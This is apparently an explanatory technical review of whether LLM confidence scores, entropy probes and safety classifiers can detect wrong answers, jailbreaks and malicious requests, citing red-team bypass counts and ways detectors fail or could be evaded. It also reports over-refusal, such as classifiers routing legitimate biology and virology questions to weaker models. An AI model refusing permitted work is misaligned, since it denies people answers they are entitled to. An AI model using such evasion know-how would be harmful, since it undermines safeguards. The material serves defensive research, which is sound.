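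*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) found almost no relationship between stated confidence and accuracy on questions about radiology reports. The highest correlation was 0.124. Grok rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 for 69.2% of its answers, so even the strictest threshold would return more than two-thirds of them. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 9 for 84.0% of its answers.

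### Why one threshold doesn't suit every field

The same score can rank answers well in one subject and badly in another. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, measured this on the roughly 12,000 exam questions in MMLU-Pro. They used the entropy of the model's probabilities when it chose an option. These are the AUROCs for two of their four models:

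| Subject | Phi-4 | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Economics | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Chemistry | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Engineering | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| All subjects | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy works better for questions that test knowledge than for those that require reasoning. Another language model labeled the questions by how many steps of reasoning they needed. For Phi-4, the AUROC was 0.59 on questions with few steps and 0.53 on those with many; for Qwen 72B, it was 0.79 and 0.73. These gaps fit their explanation but are much smaller than the gap between biology and law, so subjects must also differ in some other way. For a third model, Mistral, entropy did worse than chance in physics, chemistry and engineering, with an AUROC of 0.44 in each.

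The self-check that Phalod tested likewise helped much more on school science than on popular misconceptions. When all fields share one threshold, the overall error rate can hide such differences. Suppose that 4% of the biology answers above the threshold are wrong, and 16% of the law answers. With equal numbers of each, the system meets a 10% error limit, but 16% of the answers it gives a law firm would be wrong. A separate threshold for each field, like those Salem and colleagues used for levels of difficulty, can correct this if each field has enough marked answers.

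Some fields also have more questions with several acceptable answers. Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Education*, built an assistant for a graduate course in biological chemistry and tested scores that might detect invented answers. They found that the responses with the least confidence were either probably invented or answers to questions with more than one valid answer. If a student asks for a way to label a protein and five samples name five suitable methods, semantic entropy is at its maximum and the confidence score is zero, so a threshold would withhold all five answers even though they are right. Perez and colleagues suggest showing students the uncertainty with an explanation instead, so they can ask a follow-up question.

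The best remedy is to calibrate on marked questions from the field, but these are scarce. Perez and colleagues wrote 40 original multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o reword them to get 193. Rewording adds less evidence than new questions would, since a model that doesn't know a fact will probably get most versions wrong. Perez and colleagues allowed their teaching assistants half an hour to answer each student question. A 5% limit requires at least 59 questions. At half an hour each, writing reference answers for them would take about 30 hours, and doing so for each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subject categories would take more than 400 hours.

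Where a solver exists, a program can generate any number of labelled problems, as Yang and Wang's did. But the results may hold only for problems of that type. Gemini 4 Argon rejected all 18 impossible disk problems but only three of the 20 impossible beam problems, so even within mechanics, a test on disks would not have predicted well how it handles beams.

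## Whether confidence scores can flag malicious requests

The filters in the earlier sections withhold answers that are probably wrong. An operator who already has confidence scores may hope to use them against misuse as well, by treating low confidence as a warning sign. Researchers who tried this have reported results ranging from almost perfect detection to worse than chance, but they were often trying to detect different things.

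### Three targets and four cases

A score might detect a wrong answer, a harmful response or a malicious request, and any of these can occur without the others. If a model refuses to write a phishing email, the request is malicious but the response is harmless. If a parent asks for the right dose of a medicine and the model gives ten times too much, the response is wrong and harmful but the request isn't malicious. If the model writes a convincing phishing email, the request is malicious and the response is harmful, but the answer isn't wrong in any sense that a confidence score measures.

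With a threshold of 0.75, an ordinary confidence filter treats harmless and malicious requests like this:

| Request | Answer scored 0.95 | Answer scored 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: a chemist asks about a rare solvent | Returned | Withheld, although the question is legitimate |
| Malicious: someone asks how to poison a neighbor | Returned, and probably correct | Withheld, but only because it is probably wrong |

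A confidence threshold treats malicious and harmless requests the same way, because the score doesn't depend on the purpose of the request. A stricter threshold would stop more answers to malicious requests, but also more harmless answers with the same scores. The problem gets worse as models improve. When a model learns more chemistry, it becomes more confident in all its chemistry answers, so more of its answers to malicious questions pass the threshold.

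In these four cases, the model tries to answer. If it refuses instead, the score applies to the refusal. A model that almost always responds to a certain kind of request with "I can't help with that" gives this sentence a high probability, so the refusal counts as a confident response. Most of the results below depend on this.

### Unsafe responses from Llama 2

The best-known evidence that confidence scores can flag malicious requests comes from Tomani and colleagues, who also ran the trivia experiment described earlier. They gave Llama 2 two sets of prompts designed to draw out harmful content: adversarial questions from AttaQ, and jailbreaks from AutoDAN, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They tested three versions of the model with 7 billion parameters: the base version, the chat version that Meta had trained on human feedback, and Vicuna, which other researchers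 had trained on about 125,000 shared conversations.

In the table, AUROC measures how well low confidence picks out the unsafe responses:

| Prompts and version | Safe responses | AUROC, summed likelihood | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ, base | 7.4% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| AttaQ, Vicuna | 54.1% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| AttaQ, chat | 92.1% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AutoDAN, base | 9.0% | 0.54 | 0.24 |
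| AutoDAN, Vicuna | 11.5% | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| AutoDAN, chat | 92.5% | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For the chat version, a threshold on summed likelihood withheld 99% of the unsafe responses to AutoDAN and 10% of the safe ones. On AttaQ, it withheld 70% of the unsafe responses and 30% of the safe ones. For every 1,000 AttaQ prompts, that is about 55 of 79 unsafe responses and about 276 of 921 safe ones.

Every prompt in the test was an attempt to get harmful content, and Tomani and colleagues counted a response as safe if it contained a typical refusal phrase. Nearly all of those 276 withheld "safe" responses were therefore refusals already, and users lose nothing when a filter replaces one refusal with another. An operator cares about how many useful answers to harmless questions the filter would withhold, which the experiment didn't measure because it included no harmless questions.

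For the same reason, it can't show whether the score detected harm or just the absence of a stock refusal. The labels seem sound for AutoDAN, where three human judges rated each response and their majority verdicts matched the keyword labels exactly. But every response in this set was either a refusal or harmful. A detector of missing refusals would also flag a harmless answer, such as one about baking bread.

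Two other results suggest that the score depended on refusals. It worked well only for the chat version, which had learned to refuse most of these prompts. The base version gave harmful responses to over 90% of them, and these had hardly lower confidence than its safe responses. On AutoDAN, semantic entropy ranked the harmful responses as more confident (0.24). If harmful content itself made a model uncertain, the base version should have shown the effect too.

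The other result comes from relabeling the AttaQ responses with Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognize harmful text, instead of keywords. For the chat version, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.52, which is close to chance, while summed likelihood rose from 0.78 to 0.98. A count of hedging words such as "perhaps" rose from 0.51 to 0.92. Both scores that rose depend on response length, so they may mainly have separated long responses from short ones. The Llama Guard labels are also doubtful, because the model rated every AutoDAN response as safe, including the 7.5% that the human judges considered unsafe.

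### Why refusals are confident

Averaging uncertainty over the tokens removes most of the effect of length. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, did this for four models' responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. They measured the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token and took the average over the response. Refusals had lower entropy, and so higher confidence, than harmful outputs in all four models:

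| Model | Entropy of refusals | Entropy of harmful outputs | Largest gap in share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 57 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 53 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 48 points |

The last column shows how well the best threshold could separate harmful outputs from refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, it flags a share of harmful outputs 57 percentage points higher than the share of refusals, for example 75% against 18%. That is useful but far from a clean separation. A threshold set for one model also can't simply be reused for another, because the refusals of Qwen2.5-3B are almost as uncertain as the harmful outputs of Qwen2.5-7B.

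Shen and colleagues conclude that models "know" when they should refuse. Their own explanation of the gap requires less than that. During safety training, a model practices refusing harmful requests over and over, so it learns a small number of refusal templates. Its response to a harmful request *q* is then approximately a mixture of these:

$$P(\text{response} \mid q) \approx \sum_{r} \alpha_r \, P(\text{response} \mid r),$$

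where α_r is the weight of template *r*. Each template fixes most of the words, so the entropy is low. If a jailbreak prevents the refusal, the model has to write something it has practiced much less. Their analysis of single tokens fits this account. Words that point out a risk had the lowest entropy, and words that signal willingness to help had the highest.

They also used the finding to train the model. It wrote several responses to each of 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, and the training program rewarded the ones with the lowest entropy, without using safety labels. The share of jailbreaks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted, averaged over 20 kinds of attack, rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. So when a model with safety training is given a harmful prompt, its most confident response is usually a refusal. But confidence isn't a sign of safety in general, because the most confident response to a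 harmless prompt is usually an ordinary answer.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to decline unanswerable questions say "I don't know" with such low entropy that it cannot be used to distinguish these replies from confident correct answers. The overlap grows as training makes models more likely to say they don't know. The paper is about abstentions, but refusals on grounds of harm come from similar training and probably behave the same way. Entropy may therefore distinguish a refusal from a harmful output but not a refused malicious request from an ordinary question.

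### Flagging jailbreaks from ten tokens

A 2026 detector called SENTRY was tested on all three groups together: harmless requests, plainly malicious ones, and malicious ones rewritten as jailbreaks. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, let the model write only ten tokens. They then compute a weighted uncertainty, which they use directly as a misuse score, so a higher number means more suspicion:

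$$\text{score} = -\sum_{i} w_i \log p_i$$

Here *p_i* is the probability of token *i*, and the weight *w_i* reflects how much the meaning of the sentence changes without that token. The weights add up to 1. Uncertainty about a filler word adds little to the score because the word has a low weight. If a reply has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.58 when the second token has 80% of the weight and 0.22 when it has 20%.

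They tested eight models with 50 requests of each kind. The table gives average scores over the middle half of each group for seven of the models, along with the share of malicious requests that the model appeared to answer:

| Model | Harmless | Plainly malicious | Jailbreak | Plainly malicious answered | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
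| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |

For most models, jailbreaks that worked had much higher scores than harmless requests, but plainly malicious requests did not. Llama 2 refused all the plainly malicious requests with almost no uncertainty, so their average score was 0.01, far below that of the harmless requests. Rubenbauer and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they built SENTRY to catch attacks that succeed, and a request that the model refuses does no direct harm. But an operator who wants to know which users are making malicious requests would learn very little from SENTRY.

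Confidence scores can fail to flag malicious requests when a model answers them, as well as when it confidently refuses. Mistral and the DeepSeek model appeared to answer most of the plainly malicious requests, with scores close to those for harmless ones. This matches the confident answer to a malicious request among the four cases. However, Rubenbauer and colleagues identified refusals with a keyword search, which they warn works poorly for Mistral, as it has no standard refusal phrase. Ten tokens may also be too few to reveal a refusal by the DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers.

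SENTRY sets its threshold at the score that 75% of harmless requests fall below, so it flags about a quarter of harmless requests by design. On Llama 3 8B, it flagged every successful jailbreak, and 72% of the requests it flagged were successful jailbreaks. It also flagged a smaller share of plainly malicious requests than of harmless ones. At least three-quarters of the plainly malicious requests scored 0.15 or less, below the threshold of 0.21.

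Rubenbauer and colleagues report that SENTRY did better than Llama Guard for most models. On a larger set with 200 requests of each kind, SENTRY's F1 score for jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for Llama Guard. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. But Llama Guard, like SENTRY, was given only ten tokens of each response. It classifies responses by their content, and ten tokens often contain nothing harmful yet, so the comparison shows which detector works earlier, not which works better on a full response.

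It is also unclear whether jailbreaks get high uncertainty scores because they are malicious. Rubenbauer and colleagues rewrote only malicious requests as jailbreaks, and a harmless request rewritten in the same strange way might make the model just as uncertain. For the DeepSeek model, at least half of the jailbreak scores rounded to 0.81, which suggests that many of its replies began with the same words. These scores may reflect that unusual opening more than the harm in the request. The tests also used fixed attacks, and Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could look for prompts that keep the uncertainty low.

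### The consistency confound

SENTRY uses a single reply, whereas semantic entropy requires several. Semantic entropy could plausibly detect jailbreaks too, because a jailbreak creates a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The model might then refuse in some samples and comply in others, and this disagreement would reveal the attack.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents tested this idea. Agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed and planned the research, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Trehan and Chopra estimate that AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, analysis and writing. The agents set out to show that semantic entropy detects jailbreaks. When it didn't, they investigated why instead.

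In tests of Llama and Qwen models on two collections of harmful prompts, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of them. Depending on the test, 73% to 97% of these misses occurred because the model refused in nearly the same words every time. All the samples then had the same meaning, so the entropy was low and the prompt passed as safe. The agents that ran the tests named this the "consistency confound" and argued that better safety training makes it worse by making refusals more predictable.

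The agents counted a harmful prompt as missed by semantic entropy even if the model had refused it, so a model that consistently refused every harmful prompt could produce a miss rate of 100% without writing any harmful text. Every miss matters to an operator who wants to identify malicious users, but most don't matter to one who only wants to stop harmful responses, because the model had already refused those prompts. The remaining 3% to 27% of misses had some other cause.

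The paper passed review by three AI systems and one human expert at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The human reviewer found it technically sound but narrow. One AI reviewer pointed out that the agents had used a variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of checking whether they imply each other. The results changed greatly with the settings, and simpler baselines consistently did better, so the exact miss rates are weak evidence about other ways of measuring disagreement. Trehan and Chopra add that people had to intervene when the agents failed to notice defective outputs, and had to tone down the agents' claims.

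The mechanism is more convincing than the percentages, because it agrees with what Shen and colleagues and Rubenbauer and colleagues measured by other methods. However, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of sampling settings and found that whether a model refuses can depend on the random seed and the temperature. Semantic entropy might work when a prompt's samples mix refusals and compliance, but it would still miss a jailbreak that produces the same instructions every time.

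### How confident refusals produce both results

Suppose that refusals always have a confidence score of 0.95, ordinary answers to harmless questions 0.80, and answers to successful jailbreaks 0.60. A researcher sends the model 100 malicious requests and it answers ten of them. An operator treats low confidence as the warning sign. How well this works depends on which groups the researcher compares:

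| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 harmful responses with 90 refusals | 1.00 |
| 100 malicious requests (10 answered) with 100 harmless ones | 0.10 |
| 100 malicious requests (90 answered) with 100 harmless ones | 0.90 |

The model and the scores are the same in every row. In the first row, every harmful response scores lower than every refusal, so detection looks perfect. Tomani and colleagues made this comparison. In the second row, the 90 refused requests score higher than the harmless ones and only the ten successful jailbreaks score lower, so detection is far worse than chance. The agents' experiment resembled this row. The third row is closer to the SENTRY tests, in which nearly all the jailbreaks worked on most models.

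Safety training that makes refusals more frequent and more uniform can therefore make the few harmful responses easier to pick out among the refusals, but malicious requests as a group harder to tell from harmless ones.

The example favors the filter by assuming that harmful answers get lower confidence scores than ordinary ones. The SENTRY results support this assumption for jailbreaks on most models, but not for plainly malicious requests on Mistral. On Vicuna, even successful jailbreaks scored about the same as harmless requests. A filter on low confidence can't identify the purpose of a request, but it can add a check for some attacks with little extra work if the model usually refuses and someone has measured how many harmless answers the filter withholds.

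### Signals from before the model answers

Some detectors avoid the problem of confident refusals by using the model's activations as it processes the request, before it writes anything. Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, adapt the semantic entropy probes described earlier, training them to predict an entropy score that also takes safety into account. On Llama-3.2-3B, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.989 and classified 96.7% of the prompts correctly, compared with 58% for labelling every prompt harmful. They used about a hundredth of the computation of methods that sample repeatedly.

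This is the strongest result in favor of an entropy-based detector, but it is weak evidence for ordinary confidence scores, because the probes learn from a target that contains information about safety that those scores lack. A probe trained directly to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones might do as well without entropy. An operator who can build a target that contains safety information has in effect built a separate misuse score.

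High figures like these also depend on the choice of harmless prompts, as another study of activations shows. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied how uncertainty changes as a model reads a prompt. They converted the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, as the model normally does only after its last layer. The entropy of those probabilities gives one value for each token in the prompt.

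Average entropy was an unreliable sign of harm, so the study measured its trend. In Llama and Qwen, entropy typically falls on harmful prompts, and the best measure for these models is the share of steps from one token to the next at which it falls. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps go down and the score is 0.75. In Gemma, entropy typically rises on harmful prompts.

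Nikolenko and colleagues compared three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of ordinary harmless ones, then with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which are deliberately similar to harmful requests. These are the average AUROCs at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model:

| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts resembling harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
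| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

All three models did worse than chance with the look-alikes, because these harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. In the worst comparison for Llama, the AUROC was 0.090, so a harmless look-alike got the more suspicious score about 91% of the time. Reversing the score would not help, because ordinary harmless prompts would then rank as more suspicious than harmful ones. A second measure of trend, the rank correlation between entropy and position, also fell on Llama, from 0.798 to 0.351.

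Confident refusals can't explain this failure, since the entropy is measured on the prompt, before the model replies. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute it to overlap between the two groups and conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. Their conclusion seems right, but overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.090 means the groups differ clearly, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector relies on.

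A simple property of the text, such as its length or format, might explain both the high figures and the reversal. Nikolenko and colleagues argue that the signal is concentrated in the middle of the network, but on Llama the same measure already reached 0.931 at layer 4 of 32. A model has done little processing of meaning by that layer, which points toward such an explanation. The paper leaves comparisons with length and topic to future work.

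The look-alikes include questions about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and how to approach immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. People ask such questions for ordinary reasons, and a detector that flags them more readily than real attacks would be worse than none. Other labels are open to dispute. The benchmark labels as harmless a request for an email asking a user for login credentials, but Nikolenko and colleagues describe its phrasing and intent as close to phishing. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about which requests count as malicious.

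### Asking the model whether it will refuse

A model can also predict whether it will refuse a request and state its confidence in that prediction. Unlike confidence in an answer, this confidence is about the model's own behavior. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested how well the predictions of four leading models separated requests they went on to refuse from those they answered. The distance between the two groups (*d*′) ranged from 2.4 to 3.5 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.99 if both groups follow a bell curve.

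The models did much worse on requests near the boundary between acceptable and harmful, where *d*′ fell by 40% to 75%. A 75% fall from a *d*′ of 2.4 would leave an AUROC of about 0.66. Errors were most common for requests rated "likely harmful", one level above "borderline". High-confidence predictions from well-calibrated models were right 98.3% of the time, and the paper suggests trusting these predictions and sending the rest to a person. This doesn't work for Llama, whose stated confidence was too poorly calibrated to use.

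Even if a model could perfectly predict its own refusals, those predictions would not identify malicious requests. A model that wrongly refuses a toxicologist's legitimate question may correctly predict that refusal with complete confidence. If a malicious request is worded so innocently that the model answers it, the correct prediction is that the model will not refuse.

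## Separate scores for misuse, and combining them with confidence

A misuse score has to measure harm directly, unlike a confidence score. It usually comes from a classifier, a separate model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. The system blocks a request or response if its misuse score is above a threshold.

### Classifiers of requests and responses

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to stop its models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The process starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. The chemical-weapons version allows explanations of the properties of household chemicals but restricts help with purifying controlled ones. A language model then writes example requests and responses for each rule, which are used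 to train the classifiers. One classifier scores the request, and another scores the response at every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within set limits. For example, the false alarm rate on a public collection of longer conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

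An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a real product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

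A classifier that scores the response alone can miss harm that is apparent only alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore score the request and response together. To save computation, they first screen every exchange with a linear probe on the main model's activations. Suspicious exchanges go to a small language model trained as a classifier, and a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores decides the outcome. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each leads only to a second check. In a one-month trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

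Paid testers tried to get past this system and three others. A bypass counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious bypasses | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
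| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The saving in computation is large. The evidence that the last system is harder to bypass is weaker, because it depends on very few events. If testers found serious bypasses at the same rate as in the first system, there would be about a 12% chance of their finding at most one in 198,000 attempts. The refusal rates only approximate false-alarm rates, because some of the refused requests may have been malicious.

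### Asking a model about the purpose

An operator can also ask a language model to judge the request. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, compared two ways of doing this. The simpler one asks whether the request is harmful. In the other, the model first writes down the essential intention of the request, then answers it with that intention in mind and an instruction to follow safety rules. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded over five kinds of jailbreak:

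| Model | No defense | Asked whether harmful | Asked for the intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.6% | 2.9% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5% | 34.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 3.6% | 0.1% |

These models are now old, and the comparison is biased toward the second method. For four of the five kinds of attack, the study counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase, and an instruction to follow safety rules makes such phrases more likely. The method also made some models less helpful. In a general test of helpfulness, Llama 3's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, although Vicuna-13B's rose slightly. The general tests don't measure how often the method refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

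Writing down the intention can expose a harmful question hidden inside an innocent-looking story, but it can't reveal a purpose that the text gives no sign of. It also produces a decision rather than a number, so an operator who wants an adjustable threshold has to ask the model for a probability instead.

### When misuse is rare

Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of those and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. It flags 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Yet its AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, is about 0.998 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. AUROC doesn't depend on how common misuse is. Some activation probes reached near-perfect AUROC in the earlier tests, but nearly all their flags could still be wrong when misuse is rare.

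With the detection rate fixed at 95%, a lower false-alarm rate has these effects:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests flagged per million | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The second rate is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues reported, and the third is the refusal rate in the trial by Cunningham and colleagues. Nobody outside these companies knows how many requests are malicious, so the last column is only an illustration. If 100 requests per million were malicious, a system that refused 0.05% of requests would be wrong in at least 80% of its refusals, even if it caught every malicious request.

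These refusals may still be worthwhile. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector blocks about 105 harmless requests for each malicious one, so using it is justified if stopping one malicious request matters more than answering 105 harmless ones. That is easy to accept when the malicious request is for help with a biological weapon, but hard when it is for a rude poem. The break-even point drops to about 21 if flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused, assuming its answers are 80% as useful to ordinary users and useless to malicious ones. Each false alarm then loses only a fifth of the answer's value.

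A second detector can also reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 90 malicious requests and about 100 harmless ones among the 10,094 already flagged. Real detectors, however, tend to make the same mistakes. For example, two detectors are both likely to flag a toxicologist's question about nerve agents. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores were with each other. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

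Many requests from one account can provide more evidence than any single request. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's research suggests that making a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions. If an account sends 20 harmless requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it has only a 0.1% chance of three or more alarms. But a virologist's false alarms aren't independent, because the same subject sets them off every time. Counting them could therefore make a legitimate researcher look more suspicious than an occasional attacker.

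### Researchers with dual-use questions

An average false-alarm rate can hide a very high rate for a small group. For example, if 1,000 of a million harmless requests come from virologists, and the system flags all of those and no others, the overall false-alarm rate is only 0.1%, but the system is useless to virologists.

Anthropic did something close to this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. The system sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. It did this in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but for most requests about biology and chemistry, so a working biologist would have encountered it often. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the independent newsletter Interconnects,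 described the cybersecurity and biology filters as apparently quite sensitive.

Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

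In August, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic did not publish the number before or after the change, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

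Anthropic gives two examples of why purpose is hard to judge in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning harm could ask the same questions as a researcher about growing a pathogen or isolating a toxin.

Better classifiers can't fully solve this, because any score computed from the text alone is the same for everyone who sends that text. If 99 researchers and one attacker send the same question, the system must either refuse all 100 or help all 100. Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk techniques in cybersecurity is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Users can state both in the prompt, but an attacker can make the same claims. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos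 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Developers have therefore begun to check who the user is. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Security professionals whose work triggers these classifiers can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. Anthropic has similar programs for cybersecurity and biology. Identity checks distinguish between users who send the same text, but they exclude people without institutional backing and don't stop verified users with bad intentions.

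Other evidence about context can mislead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and search results. A harmless question can therefore trigger them because of a document the user didn't write.

Models also vary in which dual-use questions they answer. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Forbidden Science*, asked four now-outdated models 512 scientific questions, mostly about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10% and Mistral none. The test has no labels for which questions deserved a refusal, so it can't show which model was closest to right. A better model can both handle harmful requests more safely and refuse fewer harmless ones, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

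### Restricting the topic instead

An operator with a narrow product can avoid judging intent by rejecting everything off topic. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this with an algorithm called VALID. It uses a capable general model *L* and a small guide model *G*, trained only on text from the intended subject. The general model writes an answer *y* to the prompt *x*. VALID then compares the probability of that answer under the two models and accepts it if

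$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where *N* is the number of tokens and *k* is the threshold. If VALID rejects the answer, the general model tries again, up to *T* times in total, and then the system gives no answer.

In Emde and colleagues' example, the general model gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives it 0.05. For an off-topic answer, the general model also gives each token 0.1, but the guide gives it 0.01. The ratio of the general model's probability to the guide's is therefore 2 per token for the on-topic answer and 10 for the off-topic one.

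These ratios multiply over the length of the answer. Four on-topic tokens with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 16, while a single off-topic token has a ratio of 10, so a fixed cutoff of 12 would reject the on-topic answer and accept the off-topic one. Multiplying the threshold on the logarithm of the ratio by the answer's length, *N*, corrects this. The base-2 logarithm per token is 1 for the on-topic answer and 3.32 for the off-topic one at any length, so a threshold of *k* = 2 per token separates them.

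VALID can reject answers that a confidence filter would return. If the general model gave each off-topic token a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the ratio would rise from 10 to 90, so greater confidence would make rejection more likely.

The algorithm also comes with a guarantee. VALID returns an answer only if its probability under the general model is at most 2^(*kN*) times its probability under the guide. With up to *T* tries, the chance that the system returns that particular answer is therefore at most

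$$2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The guide never receives the prompt, so this limit holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks. For ten tokens, with *k* = 2 and one try, the limit is about 1 in 10 million for the on-topic answer and 1 in 100 trillion for the off-topic one.

But the guarantee covers one exact text at a time, and there are vast numbers of off-topic texts. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about one in a billion per request for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year from a test set. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so the limit allows a single response to appear at most 0.3 times a year on average, and a set of 1,000 responses to appear up to 315 times in total.

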